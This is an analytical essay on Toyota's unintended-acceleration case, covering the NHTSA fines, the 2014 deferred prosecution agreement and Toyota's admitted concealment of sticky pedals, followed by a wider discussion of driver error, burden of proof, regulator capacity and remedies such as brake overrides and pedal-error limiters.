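The Oklahoma verdict came in a private lawsuit, separate from the charge that prosecutors brought against Toyota. The two are easy to confuse because prosecutors announced the charge, which was based on statements from 2009 and 2010, less than five months after the verdict.

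### The civil fines

Once a carmaker decides that a vehicle has a safety-related defect, federal law gives it five working days to notify NHTSA. The agency alleged that Toyota had broken this rule in four recalls:

| Date | Fine | What Toyota reported late |
|---|---|---|
| April 19, 2010 | $16.375 million | Sticky pedals |
| December 20, 2010 | $16.375 million | Pedal entrapment by floor mats |
| December 20, 2010 | $16.05 million | Steering rods that could break in 4Runner and T100 trucks |
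| December 18, 2012 | $17.35 million | Pedal entrapment in the 2010 Lexus RX |

The three fines of 2010 add up to $48.8 million, and the fourth brings the total to $66.15 million. Each fine was the most the law allowed. The fine for the steering rods was slightly lower because the limit rises with inflation, and NHTSA applied the limit in force when Toyota recalled the trucks in 2005. Toyota agreed to pay all four fines, so no court decided whether it had reported late. When it settled the last case, Toyota (2012) said it was not admitting any violation.

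In April 2010 Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said that Toyota had failed to tell NHTSA about a dangerous pedal defect for almost four months, according to The Auto Channel's *Statement from U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood on Toyota's Agreement* (2010). NHTSA had set out its reasons in a letter to Toyota that it did not publish until May 2011. According to the letter's main passage, quoted by Safety Research & Strategies (2014), a Toyota employee in Japan sent instructions for the European pedal repair to the company's North American subsidiary in October 2009. Two weeks later another employee "inexplicably" told the subsidiary not to carry them out, a decision for which prosecutors later found the explanation.

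The steering case did not involve acceleration. In 2004 Toyota recalled Hilux trucks in Japan because a steering rod could crack and break. It told NHTSA that the problem was limited to Japan and it had no similar reports from the United States. A year later it recalled nearly a million vehicles in the United States for the same defect. In May 2010 NHTSA learned of complaints from American owners, which Toyota had not disclosed in 2004, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Toyota Motor Corp will Pay $32.425 Million in Civil Penalties*. *Toyota Fines*, a list kept by the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, identifies the trucks.

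The 2012 fine is awkward for Toyota because the company had already promised to reform. Early that year NHTSA noticed a pattern of trapped pedals in the 2010 Lexus RX, and it contacted Toyota in May. A month later Toyota said it knew of 63 alleged incidents since 2009 and agreed to recall 154,036 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Toyota Motor Corp. Will Pay Record $17.35 Million in Civil Penalties* (2012). The company had already paid $16.375 million for reporting the same kind of defect late.

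These sums were large by NHTSA's standards, as it had fined Toyota only $250,000 in 1994 for a late recall of Land Cruisers with defective fuel tanks. But they were small for a company whose car business took in about $184 billion in the year to March 2010, or $16.375 million about every 47 minutes. The limit also did not depend on how many cars were dangerous, so Toyota paid about $3 for each vehicle in the large floor-mat recall and about $113 for each Lexus RX.

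### The agreement of March 2014

On March 19, 2014, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Toyota Motor Corporation with one count of wire fraud, the use of electronic communications in a scheme to cheat people out of money or property. They alleged that Toyota's misleading statements had led Americans to buy its cars.

Prosecutors made a deferred prosecution agreement with Toyota on the same day. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge, put it on hold and drop it if the company keeps the terms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2014) set the period at three years and let prosecutors extend it to four if Toyota broke a term. Toyota had to admit the facts, cooperate with investigators and commit no federal crimes.

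Toyota also had to pay $1.2 billion within a week. The payment was a civil forfeiture, in which the government sues to take money it connects with a crime. It was not a criminal fine, and no court convicted Toyota. The company promised not to contest the suit or deduct the payment from its taxes.

The agreement required Toyota to pay for an independent monitor, whom prosecutors chose after consulting the company. The monitor reviewed whether Toyota's public statements about safety were accurate, whether information about American accidents reached its engineers and safety executives, and whether its field reports met NHTSA's rules. Employees could contact the monitor anonymously by telephone. The monitor could not overrule Toyota's decisions about complying with NHTSA's rules, and the monitor's tasks did not include examining the throttle or its software.

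Finally, Toyota could not contradict the admitted facts, in court or anywhere else, through its lawyers, agents or employees. Prosecutors alone would decide whether an employee had spoken for Toyota, and the company had 48 hours to repudiate the remark. It could still defend itself against private lawsuits as long as it did not dispute those facts. This mattered because Toyota was negotiating over nearly 400 injury and death cases, according to the Associated Press (2014).

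### What Toyota admitted

The conduct Toyota admitted began in 2007, when NHTSA was investigating trapped pedals in the Lexus ES 350. Toyota ran its own study and found that several models, including most of those NHTSA suspected, had features that made entrapment more likely. It did not give NHTSA the results, denied that any vehicle needed a recall, and agreed to recall only 55,000 mats. An internal email described this as a victory, because a pedal recall would have meant "upwards of $100 million + in unnecessary costs". That is about six times the maximum fine NHTSA could impose for reporting a defect late.

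After the San Diego crash in August 2009, NHTSA asked Toyota to recall eight models. Toyota's recall decision group in Japan took the position that the company should admit no defect and keep the list of vehicles as short as possible. NHTSA also asked whether Toyota had changed the shape of its pedals in production, and how it decided which models to include. Toyota did not answer at the time. It also withheld that autumn's test results for the Corolla, which was not on NHTSA's list.

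On October 5, 2009, the day Toyota gave notice of the floor-mat recall, its engineers also told CTS to begin changing the sticky pedals for American cars. They marked the work "urgent" and classed it as a "major" change, which meant the pedal would get a new part number and the factories would scrap the old ones.

On October 21 the engineers and the recall group's leaders canceled the change. They ordered employees to tell the factories by word of mouth and put nothing in writing. CTS got no written cancellation either, although Toyota's procedures required one. Toyota admitted that it did this to keep NHTSA from learning about the sticky pedals.

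On November 12 the recall group discussed what to reveal. Its leaders knew about the European cases, the canceled change and at least four sticking pedals in American cars. They decided that if they told NHTSA anything, they would say that Toyota had some reports apparently unrelated to mats, had reached no findings and had only just begun to investigate. On November 17 Toyota gave NHTSA reports on three Corollas and a few other cars, without explaining the cause or mentioning Europe. That day an employee of the group warned one of its leaders by email that Toyota could no longer separate the mat problem from the pedal problem.

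On November 25 a Toyota spokesperson nevertheless said publicly that the company was "very, very confident that we have addressed this issue". The next day the recall group told engineers not to change other North American models to reduce entrapment unless a full redesign was already under way, because the changes might look like an admission that the cars were defective.

On December 10 Toyota wrote on its American website that it was "highly confident that we have addressed the root cause of unwanted acceleration". The same day, it quietly told CTS to go ahead with the new pedals after all. This time the engineers classed the change as "minor" so that NHTSA would not notice it. That let the factories use up their stock of the old pedals in new cars. The recall group also forbade a dealer bulletin about repairing sticky pedals, a copy of which Toyota would have had to send to NHTSA.

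By early January 2010, reporters were asking about surges that floor mats could not explain, including those of an Avalon in New Jersey whose pedal had apparently stuck three times. Toyota told NHTSA about the European pedals on January 16, and at a meeting three days later it gave the agency a misleading history of the problem. A Toyota employee who had attended the meeting later read the original European reports, which used phrases such as "out of control". According to an account of the discussion, the employee exclaimed, "Idiots! Someone will go to jail if lies are repeatedly told."

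Toyota gave much the same history to the public, and it repeated to Congress that it had first learned of the American cases in October. The history differed from the later admissions in these ways:

| | Toyota's account in early 2010 | What Toyota admitted |
|---|---|---|
| First American reports | October 2009 | August 2009 |
| Engineers reproduced the fault in an American pedal | December 2009 | September 17, 2009 |
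| Work on a new pedal for American cars | Began in January 2010 | Planned in spring 2009, ordered and canceled in October |
| Time from discovery to recall | Within 90 days | More than five months |

Some internal documents that Toyota had given Congress contradicted the company's account. On March 25, 2010, Toyota listed the August incidents in reply to NHTSA's inquiries. NHTSA therefore had a corrected date before it imposed the first fine, and the prosecutors mainly added evidence of why Toyota had delayed.

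Nearly all of this comes from the Justice Department's statement of facts, which prosecutors wrote and Toyota accepted as part of a settlement. A company settling a case has little reason to argue over details. But the document quotes Toyota's own emails and engineering records, so it is much stronger evidence than the allegations in a lawsuit.

### Why the electronics do not appear

The statement of facts names two causes of unintended acceleration, floor mats and sticky pedals. It makes no allegation about the engine control module, its software, the pedal sensors or tin whiskers. It contradicts Toyota's "root cause" statements because Toyota had left the Corolla, the Highlander and the Venza out of the floor-mat recall and had not yet recalled the sticky pedals. The accusation that Toyota lied about the root cause therefore concerns floor mats and pedals, and the company did not admit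 to an electronic cause.

The lack of a charge that Toyota hid electronic faults is some evidence against a cover-up, but hardly any against an undiscovered fault. If employees had known of a dangerous electronic fault and hidden it, a four-year investigation with more than 70 interviews would have had a reasonable chance of uncovering it. But to prove fraud, prosecutors had to show that Toyota knew about a problem and misled people about it, and the company could not conceal a software fault that it had never discovered.

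### Why prosecutors chose wire fraud

The United States has had a vehicle-safety law since 1966, but Congress added criminal penalties for misleading the regulator only in 2000. The law's *Criminal Penalties* section in the U.S. Code allows up to 15 years in prison for lying to the Transportation Secretary or withholding information in the reports that the law requires. Prosecutors must show that the person specifically intended to mislead the Secretary about a defect that has caused death or serious injury, and they can act only if the Secretary asks them to. People who did not know that their offense would lead to an accident causing death or serious injury can avoid punishment by correcting the record within a reasonable time.

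The sticky pedals fit these conditions badly because NHTSA had not traced any deaths to them. The floor mats, which had caused two fatal crashes, fit better. The required request was probably not an obstacle, since the Transportation Secretary joined in announcing the charge. Safety Research & Strategies thought Toyota's internal documents were already enough to meet the law's high standard of intent. They included a January 2010 email in which Irv Miller, a vice president in North America, wrote that it was "time to come clean".

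To prove wire fraud, prosecutors had to show a scheme to deceive customers for money, but not that anyone was injured. Toyota had made its assurances in press releases and on its website. Viswanatha, Ingram and Klayman (2014) reported in *Toyota's $1.2 billion settlement may be model for U.S. probe into GM* that it was the first federal criminal case of its kind since the 1966 safety law. Attorney General Eric Holder said that the prosecutors had been "appropriately creative". He may have been praising them for finding a way to hold a company responsible, or admitting that they had used a general fraud law because the safety law was too hard to apply.

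Prosecutors described at length how Toyota had hidden facts from NHTSA but did not charge this separately, although the next large case shows that they could have. In 2015 the same office charged General Motors (GM) over faulty ignition switches, with one count of wire fraud and one of scheming to conceal material facts from NHTSA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

Preet Bharara, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, told reporters during the GM case that a carmaker's employees can lawfully put a potentially deadly product on the market, according to Claims Journal's *Problem of Corporate Siloing an Obstacle in Charging GM Employees* (2015). They break the law if they hide the problem from regulators. So even if prosecutors had thought Toyota's throttle software was dangerously designed, the design alone would not have been a crime.

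### The judge and the people nobody charged

The deferral needed a federal judge's approval, which William Pauley gave on March 20, 2014, suspending the case until March 2017. He said the case showed a "reprehensible picture of corporate misconduct" and that corporate fraud can kill. He also said he hoped the agreement was only the beginning of an effort to hold the people who made the decisions accountable.

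The agreement protected Toyota and its American subsidiaries, but prosecutors could still charge individuals. They did not charge any. Bharara said that much of the conduct had taken place in other countries, and that the rules of evidence sometimes let prosecutors use a document against a company but not against a particular employee. Corporate Crime Reporter printed his answers in *Toyota Gets Prosecution Deferred, No Corporate Crime Plea, No Individuals Charges*, which credited Toyota's lawyers with getting everything the company wanted despite "a mountain of evidence".

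In the GM case, Bharara gave a different reason, that knowledge inside a carmaker is so scattered that no single person may have understood the whole problem. This fits Toyota less well because, according to the statement of facts, the leaders of its recall group knew about the European pedals, the American cases and the canceled redesign when they decided what to withhold. Their location in Japan is a more plausible obstacle, since the agreement made Toyota's duty to produce witnesses and information from Japan subject to Japanese law.

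Prosecutors charged no individuals, which weakens the claim that the case would frighten executives. Clarence Ditlow, the director of the Center for Auto Safety, called the agreement a "complete game changer" in the *CAS Statement on Toyota/DOJ Criminal Settlement* (2014), arguing that executives now faced a real threat of jail. He was right that $1.2 billion was far more than NHTSA's fines, which the law by then limited to $35 million. But the threat of jail was weaker than he suggested, since the GM settlement a year later also led to no charges against executives.

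### Was the punishment too harsh?

Toyota (2014) called the agreement a difficult but major step toward putting an "unfortunate chapter" behind it. Its chief legal officer in North America said that the company had made lasting repairs for both defects and stood behind the safety of its vehicles. Toyota also said it had sped up its investigation of complaints, given its regional offices more authority and added four weeks to the development of new models.

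Walter Olson, a fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *The Justice Department's Unjust Toyota Fine* (2014) that the government had first found most of the alarm over Toyota to be baseless and had then punished the company for how it responded. He relied on NHTSA's findings about driver error and on how few deaths it had traced to the two defects. He saw no good evidence that recalling more cars a few months earlier would have prevented any serious crash.

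Olson is largely right about the pedals and the harm, but he understates the concealment. He wrote that Toyota told NHTSA about the sticky pedals in October 2009 and that prosecutors were complaining about a delay of a few weeks. In October Toyota was canceling the repair to keep NHTSA from finding out. It gave the agency a few incomplete reports in November and revealed the European history only on January 16, four months after its engineers had reproduced the fault. The reporting rule exists to let the regulator judge whether a defect is dangerous. A company can't defend hiding a defect on the grounds that it turned out to be fairly harmless, because the company didn't know that at the time. Toyota's engineers had described the sticky pedal as important for safety.

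Prosecutors charged Toyota over misleading statements it made between the fall of 2009 and March 2010. Toyota made them after the San Diego crash, so they could not have caused those four deaths. If NHTSA had seen the findings that Toyota withheld in 2007, it might have insisted on changing the pedal, and the 2009 Lexus that crashed might have had the new one. This is uncertain, because the agency already knew that mats could trap the ES 350's pedal and still accepted a recall of mats.

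NHTSA had identified two mechanical defects. Terence Corcoran, a Canadian columnist, went further than Olson and wrongly wrote that the government's experts had found only driver mistakes.

The size of the payment is harder to defend. Bharara called it a "clawback" of the profits Toyota had made on cars it should have recalled. But some customers would have bought those cars even if Toyota had told the truth, so the profit on all of them is probably more than the company gained by lying. The payment did not depend on deaths either. GM paid less, $900 million, the following year over a defect that Claims Journal linked to 124 deaths, while Reuters linked at least five deaths to Toyota's. But companies are not always caught, so a company that only has to return its gains when it is caught can still profit from lying, and a penalty larger than the gain can be reasonable.

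In a post for the Cato Institute, Olson also objected that prosecutors could cancel the deal over an employee's remark, keep the money and answer to no court. The ban was narrower than this suggests, because it covered only remarks that contradicted the admitted facts, and Toyota could withdraw them. The company could still deny that its electronics were defective. Olson was right about the courts, because Toyota accepted that no court could review how prosecutors used their discretion under the agreement. The same office could decide whether Toyota had broken the terms and what should follow.

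### Was it too lenient?

Safety Research & Strategies called the agreement "a good deal for Toyota". Its president, Sean Kane, said that most of the Toyotas with acceleration problems had never been recalled and that the payment did nothing for their owners. In his view, prosecutors had punished Toyota for lying about floor mats and sticky pedals, but the company had avoided the questions about its electronics.

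This criticism is only as strong as the evidence of an electronic defect. Prosecutors could not treat the Oklahoma verdict, a civil jury's finding about one crash, as proof of fraud. But Kane was right that the agreement contained no new information about the throttle. His firm hoped that NHTSA would reopen the subject by using Toyota's broad duty to cooperate.

The $1.2 billion payment also looks smaller beside Toyota's size, since it equalled between two and three days of revenue from the company's car business at the 2010 rate. Profit would be a better measure than revenue, however, and the payment was still about 18 times the four civil fines combined.

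### How the case ended

The monitor completed three years of oversight in August 2017. On August 7 prosecutors asked Judge Pauley to end the case because Toyota had kept the terms, according to the U.S. District Court, S.D. New York's *U.S. v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2017). Ratchet+Wrench's *US Asks Judge to Dismiss Toyota Acceleration Case* (2017) reported that no current or former Toyota executive had faced charges. Pauley dismissed the charge on October 5, according to The Japan Times (2017).

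The judge had little power to do otherwise. On July 12 the federal appeals court above him had sharply limited how far judges can scrutinize these agreements, in a case about the bank HSBC. It also overturned an order to publish the monitor's report on the bank, according to Savarese, Levene and colleagues (2017), in *Second Circuit Limits Judicial Scrutiny of Deferred Prosecution Agreements*. Toyota's monitor had a similar duty of confidentiality and could share nonpublic information only with prosecutors and the FBI, or have Toyota pass it to the transportation regulators. Prosecutors were satisfied that Toyota had complied, but outsiders could not check how much the company's handling of safety information had improved.

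## Who is to blame when the cause is uncertain

NHTSA found no electronic defect in Toyota's cars, an Oklahoma jury found against the company over its electronics, and federal prosecutors penalized it for misleading statements about floor mats and sticky pedals. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the three bodies were answering different questions. People on each side of the dispute have nevertheless cited one of the results as if it settled the matter.

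Arguments about blame tend to mix up four questions: what caused a particular crash, whether the car's design was unsafe, whether the company told the truth, and who could have prevented the harm. These questions can lead to different conclusions about blame. Toyota hid facts about its sticky pedals, but NHTSA traced no deaths to them. A throttle program can be badly designed without contributing to a given crash. A driver who presses the wrong pedal causes the crash, though the carmaker might have prevented it with a cheap part.

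### What each body had to establish

| Who decided | Question | Standard | Result for Toyota |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, on a recall | Does a defect cause a substantial number of failures and an unreasonable risk? | Enough evidence to win in court | Two mechanical defects |
| NHTSA, on a petition | Would an investigation be likely to end in a recall order? | The agency's own judgment | Most petitions denied |
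| Oklahoma jury, on the crash | Did a defect cause this crash? | More likely than not | Against Toyota |
| Oklahoma jury, on Toyota's conduct | Did Toyota act with reckless disregard? | Clear and convincing evidence | Against Toyota |
| Federal prosecutors | Did Toyota knowingly mislead its customers? | Beyond reasonable doubt, if the case had gone to trial | Toyota admitted the facts |

The jury needed stronger evidence to find reckless disregard than to find a defect. But reckless disregard concerned Toyota's conduct, so the higher standard does not make the jury's view of the cause any more certain.

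The same evidence can justify different results. Suppose the evidence from a fatal crash leaves a 60 percent chance of a software fault and a 40 percent chance that the driver pressed the wrong pedal. A civil jury should find against the carmaker, and a criminal court should acquit the driver. NHTSA could not order a recall based on that crash alone, because one failure is not a substantial number. If the chance of a software fault were only 20 percent, it would be correct to clear both the company and the driver, because the jury should find for the carmaker and one chance in five is still a reasonable doubt in the criminal case.

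NHTSA's denial of a defect petition is weak evidence that a car is sound, because the agency may weigh more than the technical evidence. *Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2021), its decision on a petition about Tesla's electric cars, explains that it may also consider its resources, its priorities and its chance of winning in court. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Process Improvements Are Needed for Identifying and Addressing Vehicle Safety Defects* (2011) reports that NHTSA denied 38 of the 49 defect petitions it received about all makes from 2002 to 2009, or 78 percent. The agency denied five of the six about unintended acceleration in Toyotas, citing its limited resources each time, and only one of those five involved an outside analysis or electronic testing. Six petitions are too few to show whether NHTSA treated Toyota differently.

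### The case for blaming the driver

Drivers who press the wrong pedal usually don't know it, so their sincerity is weak evidence of which pedal they pressed. Where investigators have had good data, they have nearly always found a pedal error. Telling these drivers that the car was at fault may comfort them, but it doesn't stop them from repeating the mistake, and it is unfair to the people they injured.

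Tesla's cars provide the best large data set. Brian Sparks, who was betting that Tesla's share price would fall, asked for a recall in 2019 and cited 203 crashes. NHTSA added 14 more and set aside six as unrelated. Of the other 211, 86 percent happened in parking lots, driveways and similar places. NHTSA had recorded data for 118 of the crashes. In 97 percent of the sudden-acceleration crashes it reviewed, the accelerator was pressed at least 85 percent of the way down. In 90 percent the driver did not brake, and in the rest the driver braked less than a second before impact.

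About 51 percent of the crashes occurred in the driver's first six months with the car. That fits the idea that unfamiliar pedals lead to errors, but Tesla's sales were growing quickly, so many of its drivers were new to their cars anyway.

One owner said her Model 3 was stopped, waiting for the garage door to open, when it shot into the front wall of her house. The car's log showed it moving at about 5 miles an hour when the accelerator went from released to 88 percent in roughly a second. The driver let go of the accelerator 0.9 seconds before impact and braked half a second later. Video from the car's front camera showed that the car had never stopped. The camera does not use the pedal sensors, so its video can check her memory of stopping independently, but not which pedal she pressed.

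Sparks also cited an unoccupied Model S that had rolled or slid down its owner's driveway three times in half an hour. NHTSA learned that the driveway sloped and was covered with fresh snow, and that the car stopped each time it reached the level street. The owner thought the front wheels were under power, but he also said the rear wheels were locked and dragging, as they would be if a parked car slid.

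In April 2019, a Toyota Prius ran through pedestrian crossings in the Tokyo district of Ikebukuro, killing a woman and her three-year-old daughter and injuring others. The 87-year-old driver said he had braked and the car had malfunctioned. The car's stored data showed the accelerator pressed and no braking, and inspectors found no fault in the car. In September 2021, the Tokyo District Court concluded that he had mistaken the accelerator for the brake and sentenced him to five years in prison.

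A court can also convict a driver wrongly. In 2007 a Minnesota court convicted Koua Fong Lee over the fatal crash of his 1996 Camry. He spent more than two years in prison before a judge ordered a new trial in 2010 and prosecutors dropped the case. A federal jury later put most of the blame on Toyota. Lee's car had no record of how he used the pedals. High rates of pedal error are a good reason to suspect a driver, but they can't prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt without such a record.

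### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open, and misleading instrument readings led the operators to shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Early headlines blamed human error, and the articles mentioned the confusing control room only near the end. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew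 that the sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them.

Whether Toyota's drivers belong with these operators depends on what happened in their cars. If software opened the throttle of the Camry in Oklahoma, blaming its driver would clearly fit Elish's pattern. But drivers who floor the accelerator by mistake do control the engine. Her idea describes what happens when people misplace blame, so it cannot be used to show that they did so in Toyota's case.

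Elish expected operators to take the blame soon after a highly publicized accident, but after the San Diego crash the press and Congress mostly suspected Toyota. This was perhaps because the driver was a police officer and a passenger had described the stuck accelerator on the phone. Elish limited her argument to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and left legal liability aside. She also gave a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians escaped blame.

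Her most useful point for the Toyota case is that people who say "human error" usually mean the operator's error, not the designer's. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognize the pedestrian correctly, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might be charged. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and Uber faced no charges. There was some basis for blaming the driver, who had been looking down before the crash, but she was not the only person who could have prevented the death.

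### When the design invites the error

Drivers can cause a crash that a different design would have prevented. NHTSA took this possibility seriously with the Audi 5000. Volkswagen, which imported the car, had already reshaped the accelerator in a 1982 recall and raised the brake pedal with a metal plate in 1983, but the complaint rate stayed high. According to the National Academies, researchers then compared the Audi's pedals, seats and drivers with those of other cars to find out why its drivers made more errors.

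NHTSA did less of this with Tesla. Costas Lakafossis blamed one-pedal driving in his petition and wanted the cars to make drivers occasionally lift their foot from the pedals and press the brake before a complete stop. NHTSA's *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026) gave three reasons for denying the petition in March: most electric car makers offer one-pedal driving, only a handful of collisions might fall within the alleged defect, and there was no evidence that his proposal would have prevented them.

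The first reason is weak, because if one-pedal driving causes errors, it does so in every make that has it, just as a loose mat can trap a pedal in any car. The last reason is stronger, since a regulator needs some evidence that a remedy works before it orders a recall of 2.26 million cars. But the number of relevant collisions depends on which crashes the agency counts, as its next decision shows.

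On December 4, 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition that blamed the electronics for sudden acceleration in Teslas. The agency had opened the petition case in June 2023, when it put the number of cars at 1.8 million, according to NHTSA's *Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2023). *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that the petitioner wanted the agency to reopen the 2021 case, and that it considered additional material he submitted until mid-2025. NHTSA said it had "no basis" for connecting his theory with the incidents. These included 250 crashes, 94 injuries and three deaths, according to *NHTSA Has Closed Its Case Into Unintended Acceleration Claims In New Teslas* (Anderson, 2026).

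The evidence against an electronic fault was good, though the agency examined data for only 61 crashes. The more convincing its finding of driver error, the more it matters why so many drivers made the mistake. In March the agency counted a handful of collisions that might involve the controls, and in December it attributed hundreds of incidents to drivers. It didn't compare the rates of pedal errors with and without one-pedal driving in either decision. Researchers could use Tesla's logs to help make that comparison by matching drivers of similar age and experience who had used different braking settings.

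### The case for putting the burden on the carmaker

In most American lawsuits the injured person has to prove that the car was defective, while the company holds nearly all the evidence. Examining Toyota's code took a lawsuit, a team of experts and 18 months in a secure room. Few families could pay for that, and most crashes don't involve enough money for a lawyer to take the risk. A company that had to disprove a defect would have a strong reason to keep good records and share them.

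Outsiders investigating Tesla crashes depend heavily on the company's records. In its 2021 review of 217 crashes, NHTSA had no data for 99. The data were unavailable for 80, and the agency had not obtained them for the other 19. In the garage crash, the owner's copy of the event data recorder's report omitted late braking that the car's log had captured. The agency found no other case like it, but such an error could make a careful driver look careless. The reports for several Model 3s also showed acceleration with the wrong sign, so a car gaining speed appeared to be slowing down. Tesla confirmed the mistake and corrected its software.

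The strongest objection to making carmakers rule out a defect completely is that no company can prove its software never fails. NASA could not prove this for Toyota, and road tests would miss a fault that occurs once in a billion hours. Carmakers would end up paying for a large share of ordinary pedal errors, and buyers would bear the cost through higher prices.

A milder rule would require the company to show only that driver error was the more likely explanation. A carmaker could do that easily if it had a clear record of a floored accelerator and no braking. The rule would change the result mainly in cases where the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. It seems fair for the company to lose some of those cases, since it decides what the car records. But it should not lose them automatically, because pedal errors are much more common than any fault investigators have demonstrated.

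South Korea's rule falls between the American one and a full reversal of the burden of proof. Its product liability law presumes a defect if the injured person proves that they were using the product normally, that the harm came from something under the manufacturer's control, and that such harm does not normally happen without a defect. They do not have to find the faulty part. But normal use is itself in dispute when the company says the driver pressed the wrong pedal.

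Korean courts have reached different conclusions on that point. In 2020 a Seoul court hearing an appeal ordered BMW's Korean subsidiary to compensate the family of a couple who had died on an expressway in 2018. Their car had been traveling at very high speed on the shoulder with its hazard lights on, which the judges took as a sign that the driver was trying to handle an emergency. BMW appealed to the Supreme Court, so the ruling is a weak guide to later Korean cases.

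In May 2025 a court in the city of Gangneung rejected a claim over the death of a 12-year-old boy in December 2022. His grandmother had been driving a SsangYong Tivoli, a small SUV. Its recorder showed the accelerator fully pressed and no braking in the last seconds. The family repeated the drive in a similar car and argued that a fully pressed accelerator would have made the car go faster than the recorder showed. The court was not persuaded that the test matched the conditions of the crash. The police had earlier decided not to refer the grandmother for prosecution. Both decisions can be right because they applied different standards, but they left the family with no one legally at fault. The boy's father campaigned for a law that would make manufacturers prove that their cars were not defective.

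NHTSA's 2015 denial of a petition about the Toyota Corolla shows how the burden of proof matters. Kathy Ruginis's car had gained speed with no recorded press of the accelerator. If Toyota had been obliged to explain the crash, this gap in the record would have counted against it. Instead, the petitioner had to persuade NHTSA that a recall investigation was worthwhile, and a single odd record was not enough. Denying the petition was a reasonable use of the agency's time, but it did not establish what had happened in her car.

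### A regulator that can examine software

A capable regulator could examine a company's code without making each injured family pay for an expert. The 2011 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General gives the best evidence that NHTSA was not ready to do this. It found that NHTSA's defects office had 53 employees and had never assessed whether it had enough people, or the right skills, to detect problems in electronic throttles and similar systems. Eight of the office's 23 defect investigators had taken no course on automobile technology or crashes in eight years.

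The office also had no rule for deciding when to call in outside experts. In 24 investigations of unintended acceleration across 13 manufacturers, it used outside help in three and its own research center in six. For the rest, the files don't show whether anyone had considered asking for help. Toyota met the office in June 2004 about the Camry's throttle, and the office closed the case in July without recording what they had discussed. It also lost crash data from the insurer State Farm when the manager who held them died.

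The auditors found that NHTSA had followed its procedures and that nobody had put undue pressure on its staff. They did not conclude that it had been wrong about Toyota. Safety officials in Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom told the auditors that they had not found an electronic cause of unintended acceleration either. But the auditors hired no engineers to examine the cars, so their report provides little evidence about the throttle itself. It does show that NHTSA's failure to find electronic faults before 2010 was weak evidence that there were none.

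The General Motors ignition switches are better proof that NHTSA could miss a real defect. A faulty switch could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2015), NHTSA had data on the problem as early as 2003, some of which specifically described the switch. GM did not recall the cars until 2014. Better software skills would not have helped NHTSA much, because it had trouble connecting the reports it already had.

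Reading every carmaker's code is probably beyond any regulator. NASA spent four months on a single Camry's software and did not finish. In 2012 the National Academies committee advised NHTSA to help write industry safety standards, set up a standing panel of outside experts on electronics and software, and review what skills its defects office needed, but did not ask it to read all the code. The committee also wanted event data recorders in all new cars. This is sensible advice for a small agency, though it leaves most of the detailed checking to the companies.

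A stricter version would make carmakers give NHTSA a written argument, with test results, that each critical system is safe. The agency's staff could then look for gaps and send the doubtful cases to specialists. Such a review could find weaknesses like the shared parts that Koopman criticized in the Camry's throttle before anyone had crashed. It would not show how often a weakness caused trouble on the road, so NHTSA would still need its defects office.

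### Remedies that don't depend on the cause

Several remedies can prevent crashes before anyone agrees on the cause:

| Remedy | Trapped or sticky pedal | Electronic or software fault | Wrong pedal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake override | Helps once the driver brakes | Helps, unless the same fault disables it | No effect |
| Shift lock | No effect | Helps only as the car leaves Park | Helps as the car leaves Park |
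| Pedal-error limiter | Little effect at highway speed | Might help near an obstacle | Helps near an obstacle |
| Software safety standard | No effect | Makes faults rarer | No effect |

The Transportation Department proposed requiring brake overrides in April 2012, according to the document list in the Center for Auto Safety's *Toyota Sudden Acceleration*. NHTSA has not made the rule final, though many carmakers fitted overrides anyway. An override helps only if the driver brakes, and nine out of ten drivers in the 2021 Tesla data had not touched the brake. In the few crashes where drivers pressed both pedals, the override cut the motor's power as designed. A software fault could also disable an override that runs inside the failed task, so an override on a separate processor would be safer.

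Shift locks have the longest track record. As they spread in the 1990s, reports of surges in parking lots and driveways fell substantially, according to the National Academies. American law has required them in new cars with automatic transmissions since 2010. They don't help a driver who presses the wrong pedal while pulling into a parking space, which was the more common type of parking accident in complaints about Toyotas.

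Pedal-error limiters are meant for drivers who press the accelerator by mistake. When sensors detect an obstacle close ahead and the driver suddenly floors the accelerator, the car limits its power. A United Nations regulation that took effect in 2025 sets a test in which the car stands 1 meter, and then 1.5 meters, from an obstacle and the tester presses the accelerator fully. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 kilometers an hour and at least 30 percent slower than it would have without the system. Japan will require such systems in new automatic cars from 2028.

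The limiter works the same way whatever made the accelerator reading jump, so it could also stop a surge caused by a false pedal signal. It would not stop a surge caused by a program that failed to follow the limiter's commands. Tesla's software intervened in only eight of the 61 crashes in the latest review, but that figure probably understates its value because the review does not count crashes the software prevented.

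Software standards apply while engineers are designing the car. Under the car-safety standard ISO 26262, they list the ways a system could fail and rate each failure on how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver could avoid harm. The ratings determine a safety level from A to D, and D has the strictest rules for design, testing and independent review.

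The dispute over Toyota's brakes affects that rating. A throttle that opens by itself, could kill and could do so in everyday driving is rated B if at least 99 percent of drivers could control the car, C if at least 90 percent could, and D if fewer could. NHTSA's brake tests would support a lower level for a stationary car, because an ordinary press on the brake pedal holds it still. A surge on a highway, after the driver has pumped the brakes and lost their power assistance, would justify a higher level, and engineers have to design for the worse case.

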